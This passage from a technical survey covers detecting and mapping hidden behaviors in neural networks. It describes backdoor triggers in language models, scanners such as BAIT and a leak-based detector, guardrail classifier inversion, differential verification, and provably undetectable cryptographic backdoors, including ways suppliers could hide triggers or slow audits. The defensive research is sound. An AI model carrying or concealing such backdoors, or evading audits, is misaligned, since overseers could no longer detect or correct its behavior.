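Li and colleagues conclude that the position of a trigger hardly matters, but one of their three triggers is a clear exception. The trigger "Discussing OpenAI" worked on Llama 2 in 66% of cases when placed at the start of a request and in 18% when placed at the end. On Qwen2.5, the rates were 38% and 18%.

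Word order can also be flexible. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) studies an 8-billion-parameter model whose developers planted a harmless backdoor during its original training. Three Latin words (nine tokens) make the model switch from English to French. The original order worked 98.9% of the time, four other orders at least 96%, and the complete reversal 70%.

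When the nine tokens were instead shuffled across word boundaries, the parts of the model that respond to the trigger showed almost no effect. Kulumba and colleagues think the early layers first assemble each word from its tokens, which requires the right order, and then add up the results for the three words. A sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms, which would explain why the words can be swapped.

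Some alternative triggers share few or no words with the original. Hughes and colleagues trained a backdoor into a version of Llama-3.1-8B, using several ways of referring to Joe Biden as triggers. "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama" also activated the backdoor, with success rates of up to 97%. The model had apparently learned a category close to "prominent American politician". A box around the embeddings of the planted phrases might leave out these two names, even though they are close in meaning.

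### Getting the model to leak its trigger

Bullwinkel and colleagues avoid searching the whole vocabulary by exploiting memorization. Language models can often reproduce parts of their training data, and sleeper agents seem to memorize the poisoned examples especially well. Their scanner has four steps:

1. *Leak training data.* Give the model only the markers that normally come just before a user's message, and let it continue. Repeat this with 510 different settings for how it chooses tokens.
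2. *Extract recurring strings.* Remove standard text and duplicates, group similar outputs, and find pieces that appear in at least a third of a group. Join overlapping pieces, and keep those from the largest group.
3. *Score the candidates.* Cut the strings into sequences of 2, 5 and 10 tokens. Put each sequence before a few ordinary prompts, and keep the ten sequences with the lowest loss.
4. *Test the best ones.* Add each of the ten to more prompts and measure whether the answers change in a suspicious way.

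The loss for a candidate x is an average over the prompts p:

γ · attention(x, p) + δ · entropy(x, p) + ζ · divergence(x, p),

where γ, δ and ζ are weights. The attention term measures how much the rest of the prompt draws on the candidate. In sleeper agents it tends to be low for the real trigger, because the model processes the trigger almost separately from the prompt. The entropy term is low when the model becomes unusually sure of its next tokens, as it does when it has to repeat a fixed sentence. The divergence term is low when the candidate makes the model's normal answer improbable.

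For backdoors with a fixed output, the last step measures how similar a candidate trigger makes the answers to different questions. For backdoors that insert security flaws into code, it counts the flaws with a detection program and flags the model if a candidate at least doubles their rate. The scanner can therefore find a trigger without being given the target, but someone still has to choose a test that would detect the misbehavior.

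It detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed output and 5 of 6 that wrote insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. This is encouraging, but the sample is small. If the true false-alarm rate were 20%, there would still be a 5.5% chance of seeing none.

In four of the six insecure-code models, the scanner recovered most or all of the planted trigger. In another, it found a phrase that looked nothing like the planted one but still more than doubled the rate of flaws. Finding this phrase counts as a success for detection. It also shows that the trigger set extends beyond close variants of the planted phrase, but not how far.

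The scanner has no formal guarantee. It missed models when the trigger wasn't among the recurring strings or didn't reach the top ten, and the result then looks the same as for a clean model. Microsoft, where the researchers work, recommends using it alongside other defenses. The scanner needs the model's weights, works best on fixed outputs, and may miss triggers that developers insert as fingerprints to identify a model.

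Its attention signal may also be weaker for backdoors planted during a model's original training, because these backdoors may use the same components as ordinary text and so produce less abnormal activity to detect. Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, studied the same family of French-switching models as Kulumba and colleagues. They compared the ten attention heads (the units that move information between tokens) most important for the trigger with the ten most important for the output language in ordinary text. Between three and six heads were on both lists.

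### Finding the output instead of the trigger

Shen and colleagues' tool BAIT searches for the attacker's target sentence instead of the trigger. During training, a backdoored model learns to start the target sentence after the trigger and to continue it from one token to the next. If we put the first token of the target after an ordinary prompt, it will often complete the sentence without any trigger.

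Shen and colleagues derive a lower bound on how likely this is. Let m be the number of tokens in the target, and let α be the average probability that the model produces the whole target when the trigger is present. Suppose we supply an arbitrary prompt and the first t − 1 target tokens. With a large vocabulary, and unless the share of poisoned training examples is tiny, the average probability that the next token is correct is at least about

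α^((t + 1)/m).

For α = 0.8 and a ten-token target, the bound is 0.78 at the last token and higher at earlier tokens. The proof assumes that the trigger and target occur only in poisoned examples, so the beginning of the target is strong evidence of the trigger. It also assumes that the model predicts each target token about equally well. Real models can fall below the bound because these assumptions don't always hold.

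BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as the first token of a sentence and extends each one, using 20 ordinary prompts. A sentence that stays highly probable across all 20 prompts is suspicious. This reduces the search from 32,000⁷ possible seven-token sentences to 32,000 starting points.

Common opening words make this less reliable. One planted target began "We have kidnapped you". After "We", the model's average probability for "have" was 0.68 over a large sample of prompts, but only 0.17 on one set of 20, where "are" averaged 0.26. Always choosing the most likely token on that set would have led to a harmless sentence about web developers. BAIT therefore looks one token ahead when several tokens have similar probabilities.

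In Shen and colleagues' tests on 153 models, BAIT scored 0.98, compared with an average of 0.61 for the adapted trigger inversion tools. But it returns the output rather than the trigger. In set inversion terms, it helps us find Y, and we still have to compute the preimage. Finding Y is useful for language models because a defender often doesn't know which output to look for.

*ICLScan* presents a method that needs only a model's public interface, not its weights. According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, the method puts examples of a made-up backdoor in the prompt and checks how readily the model follows them, because poisoned models tend to pick up such backdoors more easily than clean ones. It requires knowing the target behavior, and it doesn't recover the trigger or the target.

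Bullwinkel and colleagues ran both tools on their own fixed-output models. The table shows the share of poisoned models that each method detected:

| Model | Poisoned models | BAIT | ICLScan | Leak-based scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-3-270m | 6 | not finished in 24 hours | 66.7% | 83.3% |
| Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6 | 42.8% | 0% | 66.7% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92.3% | 33.3% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 76.9% | 41.6% | 83.3% |

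The leak-based scanner did best in every row, even though ICLScan received the exact target sentence. But its lead over BAIT is small on the two larger models, and those are the models the scanner's own developers tested it on. BAIT's percentages also don't match whole numbers of models out of 6 or 12, so it may have been tested on a slightly different number of models. BAIT often scored another sentence higher than the real target, so it needed a second language model to judge which sentences looked malicious.

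### Reading a trigger from the weights

All of these methods run the suspect model. Khilar instead looks only at how fine-tuning changed the model's weights, subtracting the original model's weights from the suspect's and measuring how strongly the difference acts on each token in the vocabulary.

The raw scores are almost useless, because fine-tuning tends to amplify the same tokens whatever the task. The rankings from two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token's score with its scores in a few clean fine-tuned versions of the same original model, and looks for a token that stands out only in the suspect model. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the highest-ranked of 49,152 tokens was "ledger".

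The method's top candidate was a token from the planted trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors, but for none of the models whose attacker had adapted the training to defeat the method. All 14 were in models with well under a billion parameters, and the method requires the original model. Cryptographers have proved that, for some kinds of networks, an attacker who sets the weights directly can hide a backdoor from any efficient inspection.

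A single token is a good lead, since an auditor can try phrases that contain it. But Khilar doubts that recovering the exact phrase is a well-defined goal, because installing one trigger probably makes similar phrases trigger the behavior too. Khilar therefore calls the result a trigger-equivalent token.

### Triggers that aren't phrases

Some backdoors respond to a property of the input rather than a particular string. Hughes and colleagues trained models to write negatively about a certain person whenever a prompt discussed them, with no added trigger word. The trigger set then includes every prompt that discusses the person, by name or by description. A list of suspicious tokens might include the name, but an auditor who didn't already suspect that the person was the target would have little reason to test it.

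*MetaBackdoor* (2026) describes backdoors triggered by input length. The set "all prompts of at least 90 tokens" is easy to describe, but it contains an enormous number of strings with no words in common. BAIT failed to detect these backdoors. A defender could find one by testing prompts of many lengths, but only if they thought of length as a possible trigger.

The trigger may also not be in the text at all. *You Are the Trigger* (Krčo, Dodd and colleagues, 2026) showed that speech models can learn to misbehave when the speaker is a particular person using their natural voice, yet correctly transcribe the same words from someone else. This backdoor's preimage is a set of sound recordings, so a search over text can't find it.

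### Recovering a prompt from its activations

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that different prompts almost always lead to different hidden states, the lists of numbers that a model computes internally for each token. For a standard type of language model with random starting weights, the probability that any two different prompts share the same final hidden state is zero, and ordinary training keeps it at zero. The researchers also compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts in real models and found no matches.

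Their algorithm, SIPIT, uses this to reconstruct a prompt exactly. It needs the hidden states at one layer for every position in the prompt. The state at the first position depends only on the first token, so SIPIT tries tokens until one produces a matching state. It keeps that token and repeats the search for each later position. In tests on GPT-2 Small, it recovered every token of 100 prompts, each 20 tokens long, in about 28 seconds per prompt.

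SIPIT is fast because it can use a prompt's hidden states to confirm each token separately. For a five-token prompt and a vocabulary of 32,000, it needs at most 5 · 32,000 = 160,000 trials, compared with about 3 · 10²² for a search through whole strings. But the hidden states come from running the prompt, so a defender looking for an unknown trigger has none to match.

Calculating a hidden state that would make the model misbehave doesn't help either. There are only finitely many prompts up to a given length, so almost certainly none of them produces that state.

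The theorem is also compatible with large trigger sets. Each hidden state identifies one prompt, but the model uses that state to choose the next token from a limited vocabulary, so a great many prompts lead to the same choice. Inverting a behavior means finding all of those prompts, and inverting a hidden state recovers only one. SIPIT could still help after an incident if someone had saved the hidden states but not the text. It would recover the prompt that set off the backdoor, and investigators could then test variations of that prompt to see what else triggers it.

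## Can policy violations and hidden conditional behaviors be mapped?

For small controllers, engineers already map the inputs that lead to unsafe actions, then use the maps to block those actions or retrain the controller. Language models are harder because they are larger and because set inversion needs a target output set, and nobody can write down the set of all harmful answers. An auditor can still map close substitutes: the inputs that a harm classifier flags, the inputs on which a suspect model and a trusted one disagree, or a model's behavior on every prompt that fits a template.

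### Writing down the behavior

Marzari, Trotti and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Control Barrier Function via Probabilistic Enumeration for Safe Reinforcement Learning Navigation*, give an example in which a network steers a small boat. Seven sensor readings, each within a fixed interval, describe a situation where the boat is near the shore and must not turn left. The network scores three actions and takes the one with the highest score. If a₁ is the score for turning left, the unsafe outputs are those with

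a₁ ≥ a₀ and a₁ ≥ a₂.

These two linear inequalities define Y, and the seven intervals define the domain.

The ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks have similar rules. Each network scores five possible advisories and recommends the one with the lowest score. One rule says that "clear of conflict" must never get the highest score when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. A violation is therefore four linear inequalities, each comparing the "clear of conflict" score with one of the others. This rule fails for 34 of the 45 networks. For one of them, the counting method of Marzari and colleagues gave a lower bound of 2.35% on the violation rate.

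No list of inequalities separates harmful answers from harmless ones. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh et al., 2025) notes that harmfulness has no complete formal specification, and that no program can decide for every piece of code whether it is secure. An evaluation therefore has to choose a test, such as a string search, a code scanner or a classifier, and any guarantee covers only what that test detects.

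The domain is also hard to choose for text. A slightly brighter photo still shows the same object, so small changes to an image form a natural region to check. Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Red-Teaming* that text has no comparable region that is both meaningful and practical to analyze.

### Unsafe regions of small controllers

A controller can do well in tests and still have unsafe inputs, even when the rule is simple. In *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) trained more than 250 controllers to reach a target in a simulated plane without hitting anything. The five best had no collisions in 100 random trials, but a verifier found unsafe inputs for all five.

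A shield can prevent the collisions. It is a separate program that checks each action against the safety rules and replaces any action that breaks them. In this task, the shield overrode only 5 to 11% of actions, but running it at every step made the computation take 31 to 40 times as long. Corsi and colleagues therefore used a map to decide when to run it:

1. They split the domain into boxes with the sampling tool ε-ProVe, which labels each box as apparently safe or unsafe.
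2. They checked the apparently safe boxes with Marabou, a complete verifier, and relabeled any box with a counterexample as unsafe.
3. They merged the unsafe boxes, about 60,000 on average, into fewer and larger ones, so that the controller could quickly look up whether its current state was in one.

The shield then ran only in the unsafe boxes, on 29 to 45% of the steps, and computation took 13 to 22 times as long as without a shield. Merging may add some safe states to the unsafe boxes, but this only makes the shield run more often than necessary. Step 2 took about two hours per controller. Corsi and colleagues skipped it in a second task, robot navigation, so the guarantee there is only statistical.

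The map has to be an outer approximation of the unsafe set, because the shield is off everywhere else. Someone also has to know how the environment responds to each action and express the safety rules in logic, so even here the specification takes work.

Marzari, Trotti and colleagues used enumerated unsafe regions to correct a wheeled robot's speed and steering. In a real room, the collision rate fell from 24.9% to zero and the success rate rose from 72.7% to 100%, averaged over ten trajectories. The correction also kept the robot away from obstacles that its sensors detected along the way, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the enumerated regions.

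Retraining can use unsafe regions as well. In *Improving Policy Optimization via ε-Retrain* (Marzari, Liu and colleagues, 2024), each collision during training defines a small box around the state just before it. Some later training episodes start inside these boxes, which gives the controller more practice in situations where it has failed. The researchers then enumerated the violations in three such boxes for four training algorithms. The violation rate was lower with the extra practice in 10 of the 12 comparisons. With one algorithm, it fell from 0.59% to 0.22% in the worst box. In the other two comparisons it rose, once from 0.8% to 1%.

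### Training on regions instead of single counterexamples

Clement and colleagues put the enumeration inside the training loop for safety certificates, the networks described in the first section that mark which states of a system are safe. The usual method searches for violations with a gradient attack, retrains on the states it finds, and calls a formal verifier when the attack finds no more. If the attack has missed a violation, the verifier uses a lot of computation and the certificate still needs more training.

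Their version replaces the attack with decision trees like those in RF-ProVe:

1. Label random states by whether the current certificate gets them wrong, and train the trees to find boxes full of errors.
2. Draw states from these boxes and keep only the real violations.
3. Retrain the certificate on them, and recompute the boxes at regular intervals.
4. When no new violations turn up for a while, call the verifier. If it finds a counterexample, add it to the training data and continue.

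The boxes can be approximate. A box that includes correct states wastes some samples, but step 2 filters out those samples. If the boxes miss a violation, the verifier can still catch it, and only the verifier can approve the final certificate.

The table compares the two methods' results, averaged over three runs. "Certified" is the share of truly safe states that the finished certificate marks as safe, estimated from simulations.

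| Task | State variables | Certified, gradient attack | Certified, enumeration | Time, gradient attack | Time, enumeration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 96.9% | 97.4% | 219 s | 108 s |
| Unicycle | 3 | 94.3% | 94.6% | 5,793 s | 1,287 s |
| Model race car | 4 | none in 150 min | 61.6% | – | 1,729 s |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 45.9% | 45.0% | 8,326 s | 1,970 s |
| Robot arm | 6 | 49.0% | 69.9% | 7,955 s | 1,732 s |

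Enumeration was faster on every task, but the gradient attack's times on the unicycle and robot arm varied so much between runs that the ratios are only rough. The certified share improved clearly on the robot arm, hardly changed on the pendulum and unicycle, and fell slightly on the cart-pole, where the unsafe set has curved edges that boxes fit badly.

More counterexamples alone don't explain the gain. Clement and colleagues also drew states at random from the whole domain and kept the violations. On the robot arm, this produced no certificate in 5,000 rounds of training, while enumeration produced one in about 2,100.

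They then used the race car's certificate as a shield, which lets the main controller act if the predicted next state is still certified and otherwise switches to a backup controller. In five simulated runs with obstacles, the car crashed every time with the main controller alone, four times with the backup alone, and never with the shield. The shield intervened in 58% of steps on average. A real model car with the same shield also got around six obstacles on a track it hadn't seen before. The safety proof assumes that a neural network exactly predicts the car's motion under the backup controller. No real car meets that assumption, so the driving tests provide evidence that the proof doesn't.

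### Inverting a harm classifier

Many companies protect a language model with a guardrail classifier, a second model that scores prompts or answers for harmfulness and blocks those that score above a threshold. We can invert this condition to map the text that the classifier flags. The map will include false alarms and omit any harmful text that the classifier misses.

Kezins and colleagues tried to prove that classifiers catch every text in certain regions of harmful content. They trained three, based on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. Bounds on a whole language model get looser with every layer, so they analyzed only the last step. By then, the model has turned the text into a list of numbers x, and the classifier computes w · x + b and squeezes the result into a score between 0 and 1. Squeezing preserves order, so the lowest score in a box is at the point where w · x + b is smallest. With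 lower limits lᵢ and upper limits uᵢ, that minimum is

Σᵢ min(wᵢlᵢ, wᵢuᵢ) + b.

Suppose w = (2, −1) and b = −1, and the box is [1, 2] × [0, 1]. The minimum is 2 − 1 − 1 = 0, which corresponds to a score of 0.5, so the classifier provably flags the whole box at a threshold of 0.48 but not at 0.8.

This calculation is exact and takes almost no time. To define the harmful region, Kezins and colleagues ran 10,000 toxic texts through each of the three classifiers and drew boxes around the resulting points, either one box for all of them or one per cluster. Every attempt failed because the boxes contained points that the classifier would let through.

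Some of the toxic texts themselves scored between 0.002 and 0.07, far below the thresholds. A box around all 10,000 points fails if the classifier misses even one of those texts, and running the classifier on the texts is enough to find such a miss. In testing, the Llama classifier caught all 100 harmful texts and wrongly flagged only 3 of 100 harmless ones, but a map of everything it flags would still leave out some plainly toxic texts.

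The boxes also define harm imperfectly. For the Llama classifier, a single box contained only 23% of new harmful texts. A point in a box may not correspond to any text, so the method can't turn a failure into a readable prompt.

Kezins and colleagues also fitted bell-shaped distributions to the toxic texts' points and calculated how much of each distribution the classifier would flag. The results were 90% for GPT-2, 80% for Llama and 55% for BERT. Lowering BERT's threshold from 0.48 to 0.13 raised its figure to 100%, but BERT then also flagged 59 of the 100 harmless test texts. These percentages describe the fitted distributions, and real harmful prompts may be distributed differently.

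### Mapping where two models disagree

An auditor who doesn't know what misbehavior to look for can compare the suspect model with a trusted one, such as the original from which someone made the suspect by fine-tuning. The disagreement set is

{ x in C : the two models give different answers to x }.

The inputs on which a fine-tuned model and a trusted model behave differently are the preimage of "different" under a function that runs both models on the same input and compares their outputs. If fine-tuning planted a hidden behavior, this set contains the inputs that trigger it, unless the trusted model behaves the same way on them.

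The tent network from the earlier sections can be the trusted model, g = ReLU(s) − 2·ReLU(s − 1), which shows the behavior when g ≥ 0.9. Suppose the suspect network has a slightly different weight:

g′ = ReLU(s) − 1.9·ReLU(s − 1).

The trusted network shows the behavior for s from 0.9 to 1.1, and the suspect network shows it for s from 0.9 to about 1.111. The two differ only in the strip between 1.1 and 1.111, which fills about 1% of the square.

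If we bound the networks separately, even perfect bounds give [0, 1] for both, so we learn only that g′ − g lies between −1 and 1. But most of the calculation is the same in both networks and cancels out, leaving g′ − g = 0.1·ReLU(s − 1), which lies between 0 and 0.1. Differential verification uses this cancellation by tracking the difference between the networks layer by layer. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) illustrates the extreme case of two identical networks, where this method gives exactly zero, while separate bounds accumulate errors.

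*Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) introduces VeryDiff, a tool that tracks the difference between two networks. The paper uses it to check whether a pruned network, one with some connections removed, still behaves like the original. Tracking the difference helped prove that the two networks' scores differ by no more than a set tolerance. On handwritten digits, VeryDiff completed 352 such proofs, while the general verifier α,β-CROWN completed 175. However, α,β-CROWN found more counterexamples, 110 against 62, so it may be the better tool for finding a disagreement quickly.

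Tracking the difference did not help to prove that two classifiers always choose the same label. When the top two scores are almost equal, a tiny difference between the networks can change the label, so a bound on the difference settles nothing. Teuber and colleagues therefore ask for the same label only where the trusted network is confident. If it gives a label a probability of at least δ, that label's score exceeds every other score by at least

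ln(δ/(1 − δ)).

For δ = 0.9, the lead is about 2.2. If every score differs between the networks by less than 1.1, the highest score stays highest and the suspect network outputs the same label. With this weaker requirement, VeryDiff completed 77 proofs for networks that classify particle collisions, compared with 18 for α,β-CROWN.

VeryDiff cuts a region in half when a proof fails. An analyst could discard the pieces where the networks provably agree, and the remaining pieces would form an outer approximation of the disagreement set. This could miss a backdoor, because the confidence requirement excludes inputs on which the trusted network is unsure, and an attacker could place the trigger among them.

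The method works best when the two networks have similar weights, and its advantage can shrink as the weights diverge. *SimCert* (2026) relies on the same similarity to certify that a compressed network behaves like the original. Fine-tuning changes behavior on purpose, so most of the disagreement set may be intended improvements, and an auditor would still have to sort through the set.

### Testing every prompt in a template

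These tools don't yet prove anything about the text that goes into a large language model, but if the domain is small enough, we can simply test all of it. Suppose an auditor suspects that a model writes insecure code after a certain date. A template fixes the whole prompt except for one slot:

"Today is [date]. Write a login page for my website."

Twenty years contain about 7,300 dates. If the model always chooses its most likely next token, generating one answer per date and running a code scanner on each gives the exact preimage within this template, as far as the scanner can recognize insecure code. This leaves no date undecided. The resulting map shows whether the bad dates all come after a certain day or all fall in one year.

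The auditor can also use the template to look for hidden behavior without defining harm. They can pick a question whose answer shouldn't depend on the date, such as whether 91 is prime, and look for dates on which the answer changes. Running a trusted model on the same 7,305 prompts would give the exact disagreement set for the template.

If the model chooses its words partly at random, the auditor needs a threshold, say 1%, and the preimage becomes the set of dates on which the probability of insecure code is at least 1%. If the true probability for a date is 1% or more, the chance of seeing no insecure code in n answers is at most 0.99ⁿ. To be 99.9% confident about all 7,305 dates together, we need

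7,305 · 0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.001,

which gives n = 1,573 answers per date, or about 11.5 million in total. This is a lot of computation, but feasible for short answers. A threshold of 0.1% would take about ten times as many.

Dates with no insecure answers are outside the preimage, at the stated confidence. A date with one insecure answer may also be outside it, because even if the true probability were 0.1%, there would be a 79% chance of at least one insecure answer among 1,573. Such dates stay undecided until the auditor draws more answers.

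For behaviors that show in the first token, such as answering "yes" instead of "no", sampling is unnecessary because a single run of the model gives the probability of every possible first token. BEAVER, a tool by Wadhwa and colleagues, extends this to longer answers by building a tree of possible answers and always continuing the most probable unfinished one. Suppose the complete answers found so far have a total probability of 0.95 for harmless code and 0.02 for insecure code. The remaining 0.03 could be harmless or insecure, so the probability of insecure code is between 0.02 and 0.05. This is enough to prove that the date is above the 1% threshold.

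BEAVER was tested on models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, checking for leaked private data, insecure code and toxic language. With the same budget, it proved up to 7.6 times as many prompts risky as a sampling method did. Long answers are harder to check because the probability spreads over so many continuations that much of it may remain unexplored.

The number of prompts in a template grows quickly with each variation. Ten wordings and five date formats turn 7,305 prompts into 365,250, and a second date slot in the original template gives over 53 million. For templates too large to test completely, Wadhwa and colleagues sample prompts and estimate what share of the template's prompts is risky, but sampling could miss a behavior triggered by only one date.

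Even a complete map covers only prompts that fit the template. A model that writes safe login pages on all 7,305 dates may still write insecure payment software on one of them. It may respond to "next spring" but not to a full date, or only when the date appears in a file it opens during a task. It could also infer the year from a news headline in a prompt that contains no date.

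## What prevents set inversion from scaling?

Three obstacles keep set inversion from scaling to large models. The problem is hard in the worst case, even for networks with a single hidden layer. Ordinary models have too many inputs and units to split one at a time. And an attacker can hide a backdoor, in some cases so well that finding it would require breaking modern cryptography. Better software and faster computers help a lot with size, but much less with the other two.

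### Logic puzzles inside networks

Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* (2017) that it is NP-complete to decide whether any input in a region makes a ReLU network produce a given kind of output. They did this by turning logical formulas into networks. A formula combines true-or-false variables with "and", "or" and "not", and the problem is to decide whether some choice of values makes it true. Every known algorithm for this problem takes exponential time on some formulas.

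The tent network from the earlier sections already encodes a small formula, "A or B, but not both". Write 1 for true and 0 for false. Then g is 1 at (1, 0) and (0, 1), and 0 at (0, 0) and (1, 1). But g is also 1 at (0.5, 0.5), and "half true" isn't a legal value. A second output can exclude such points by adding up one small tent per variable,

ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.5),

which is zero when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between. If we require g ≥ 1 and a second output of at most zero, only (1, 0) and (0, 1) remain.

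Longer formulas work the same way. Suppose one condition is "A or B or not C", and let a, b and c be the values of the variables. The unit ReLU(c − a − b) outputs 1 if the condition is false and 0 if it is true. If the network subtracts one such unit per condition from 1, its output reaches 1 only when every condition holds. A formula with v variables and k conditions needs one hidden layer of k + 2v units. A method that was fast for all ReLU networks could therefore solve any formula quickly.

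Counting the bad inputs is harder still. Each choice of values that makes the formula true corresponds to exactly one bad input, so counting the bad inputs also counts the formula's solutions. Marzari and colleagues used this one-to-one match to prove that their counting problem is #P-complete. They needed it because the counting version of an NP-complete problem isn't automatically #P-complete.

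### What the hardness theorems leave open

These theorems concern the worst networks anyone could build. They don't show that a network trained to recognize traffic signs is among them.

The best evidence about practical difficulty comes from VNN-COMP, an annual competition for verification tools. The organizers run every tool on rented computers of equal cost and set a time limit for each problem. Tools earn 10 points for a correct answer and lose 150 for a wrong one. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report the results of 13 tools on 3,618 problems in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

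The ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks have 300 ReLUs each, far too many to try every sign pattern. When researchers first checked these networks, the problems took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026 three tools solved all 186 problems within a limit of 116 seconds per problem, and α,β-CROWN solved many of them in about two seconds each.

One set of problems consists of 100 networks that encode random logic formulas with 2 to 100 variables. Half of the formulas have a solution. Four tools solved all 100 problems. This is consistent with the theorem, because ordinary logic solvers also solve random formulas of this size easily.

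NNV and n2v found a solution for all 50 formulas that have one, but did not prove for any of the other 50 that no solution exists. Anyone can check a bad input by running the network once, but no known type of proof that a network has no bad inputs is comparably short for every network. Ruling out a backdoor requires proving that no input triggers it.

Difficulty also depends on how a network is written, not only on what it computes. ReluSplitter rewrites a network so that it computes the same function but has more unstable units. The preimage of any behavior stays the same, but linear relaxation is inexact at more units. On 120 problems that mix original and rewritten networks, α,β-CROWN and one other tool solved all of them, PyRAT solved 78% and Bright 68%. A supplier could use this kind of rewriting to slow down an audit without changing the network's behavior.

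### Too many inputs, too many units

Splitting the input space, as SIVIA does, is infeasible for images. Halving each pixel's brightness range just once for a 784-pixel image of a handwritten digit gives 2⁷⁸⁴, or about 10²³⁶, boxes. Each box would still span half the brightness range in every pixel, which is usually too wide for useful bounds.

With neuron splitting, the number of unstable units matters instead, but convolutional networks have many units. The small convolutional network that Björklund and colleagues used for traffic signs has 28,800 units in its first layer because it applies 32 filters at 30 × 30 positions. This number grows with the size of the photo. Their convolutional networks were slower to analyze than their fully connected ones, despite having fewer parameters.

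If all 28,800 units were unstable, they would allow about 10⁸⁶⁷⁰ sign patterns. A tool doesn't have to visit them all, because it can stop splitting a piece once the bounds on that piece are tight enough. The number of pieces needed depends heavily on which units the tool splits. On the cart-pole controller, PREMAP missed its coverage target after more than 4,600 rounds of neuron splitting, while PREMAP2 reached it in about 16. Exponential growth limits what splitting can achieve, but a tool can also be slow because it chooses its splits badly.

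### How large a network can verifiers handle?

The largest network in the 2026 competition was VGGNet16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. α,β-CROWN solved all 18 problems about it within a total budget of six hours. Each problem was to determine whether small changes to a photo could alter the label. The number of values allowed to change ranged from one to all 150,528.

The table shows how α,β-CROWN, which won the competition, did on some of the more demanding sets of problems.

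| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 32 of 32 |
| Image generators | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 20 of 21 |
| VGGNet16 | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 of 18 |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |
| Traffic signs, binarized weights | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 2,700 to 12,288 | 36 of 45 |

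The number of parameters isn't a good guide to difficulty. The transformers are the smallest image classifiers in the table, but α,β-CROWN solved only 62% of their problems. The designers had removed the easiest problems, as they did for CIFAR-100. For the traffic-sign networks, α,β-CROWN found 36 counterexamples, but no tool proved any properties.

Transformers are difficult because attention is much harder to bound than ReLUs. It multiplies computed quantities together and applies softmax in the middle of the network, where an analyst can't leave it out. The designers had already simplified these transformers, which have two or three layers and three attention heads and label only about 60% of ordinary CIFAR-10 photos correctly. The problems allow each pixel to change by at most 1/255 of its range.

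Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems. If the proofs are sound, this would be a big advance over α,β-CROWN. But these problems are a poor test of soundness because the designers had removed photos for which an attack succeeded, so a faulty tool that labeled every problem safe could also get a perfect score. ACT gave ten wrong or unsupported answers elsewhere in the competition.

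*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) already listed the largest networks of 2026, VGGNet16 and the transformers. A language model with 8 billion parameters is about 100,000 times as large as the larger transformer, and its inputs are discrete.

The competition's text problems don't require tools to analyze a language model. In the safeNLP problems, a fixed model turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and the tools analyze only a small classifier that takes those numbers as input. For each problem, the tools must determine whether the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in a box drawn around several rewordings of one sentence. Two tools solved all 1,080 problems. In 662 of them, the box contained a point that the classifier gets wrong, though this point may not correspond to any sentence.

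### Why verifying a property is easier than mapping a preimage

These results overstate what set inversion can do, because verification is easier. A verifier can stop at the first counterexample, and it can prove a property without locating the inputs that come close to violating it. In the tent network, a single pass of linear relaxation over the whole square proves that g never exceeds 1, but mapping the inputs where g is at least 0.9 took 46 pieces when we split only the inputs.

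Most verification problems start from a small region around one photo. An inverse problem may start from the whole valid domain, where the usual bounds are almost useless, as Kotha and colleagues point out. Proving that VGGNet16 keeps its label near one photo is therefore a much smaller task than finding every photo that gets that label.

The competition doesn't reward mapping. NNV can construct the complete set of counterexamples for some networks, but a tool earns full points for one.

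Advances in verification still help preimage tools, which use the same bounds. A method added to α,β-CROWN in 2025 removes the parts of a piece that are already proved safe and tightens the hidden-layer bounds on what remains, much as a contractor shrinks a box. On one control problem, it cut the running time by more than half.

### Backdoors that are hard to find by design

A verifier can find some counterexamples that a gradient search misses. The competition's SoundnessBench contains 60 problems, many with counterexamples that its designers planted where gradient attacks would struggle to find them. SuperSimple, a basic gradient-based search tool, found none of them, while α,β-CROWN found 45. α,β-CROWN's branching algorithm can narrow in on a counterexample by ruling out the inputs around it, so a misleading gradient doesn't stop it.

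Cryptography can hide a backdoor much better. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) consider a supplier who trains a classifier for a customer and keeps a secret key. With the key, the supplier can change the classifier's answer on any input by altering the input slightly. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish this classifier from an honestly trained one noticeably better than by guessing.

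What this means depends on what the customer can see:

- *Black-box undetectability* applies to a customer who can run the classifier on any input but can't look inside. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a supplier can add such a backdoor to any classifier, provided that secure digital signatures exist. The customer can't efficiently find even one input on which the backdoored and the original classifier differ.
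- *White-box undetectability* applies even when the customer has the complete description of the network, including its weights. Goldwasser and colleagues proved this only for certain shallow networks whose hidden layer has random weights. One version assumes that a problem called continuous learning with errors is hard, and another assumes the same about finding a sparse pattern in noisy data.

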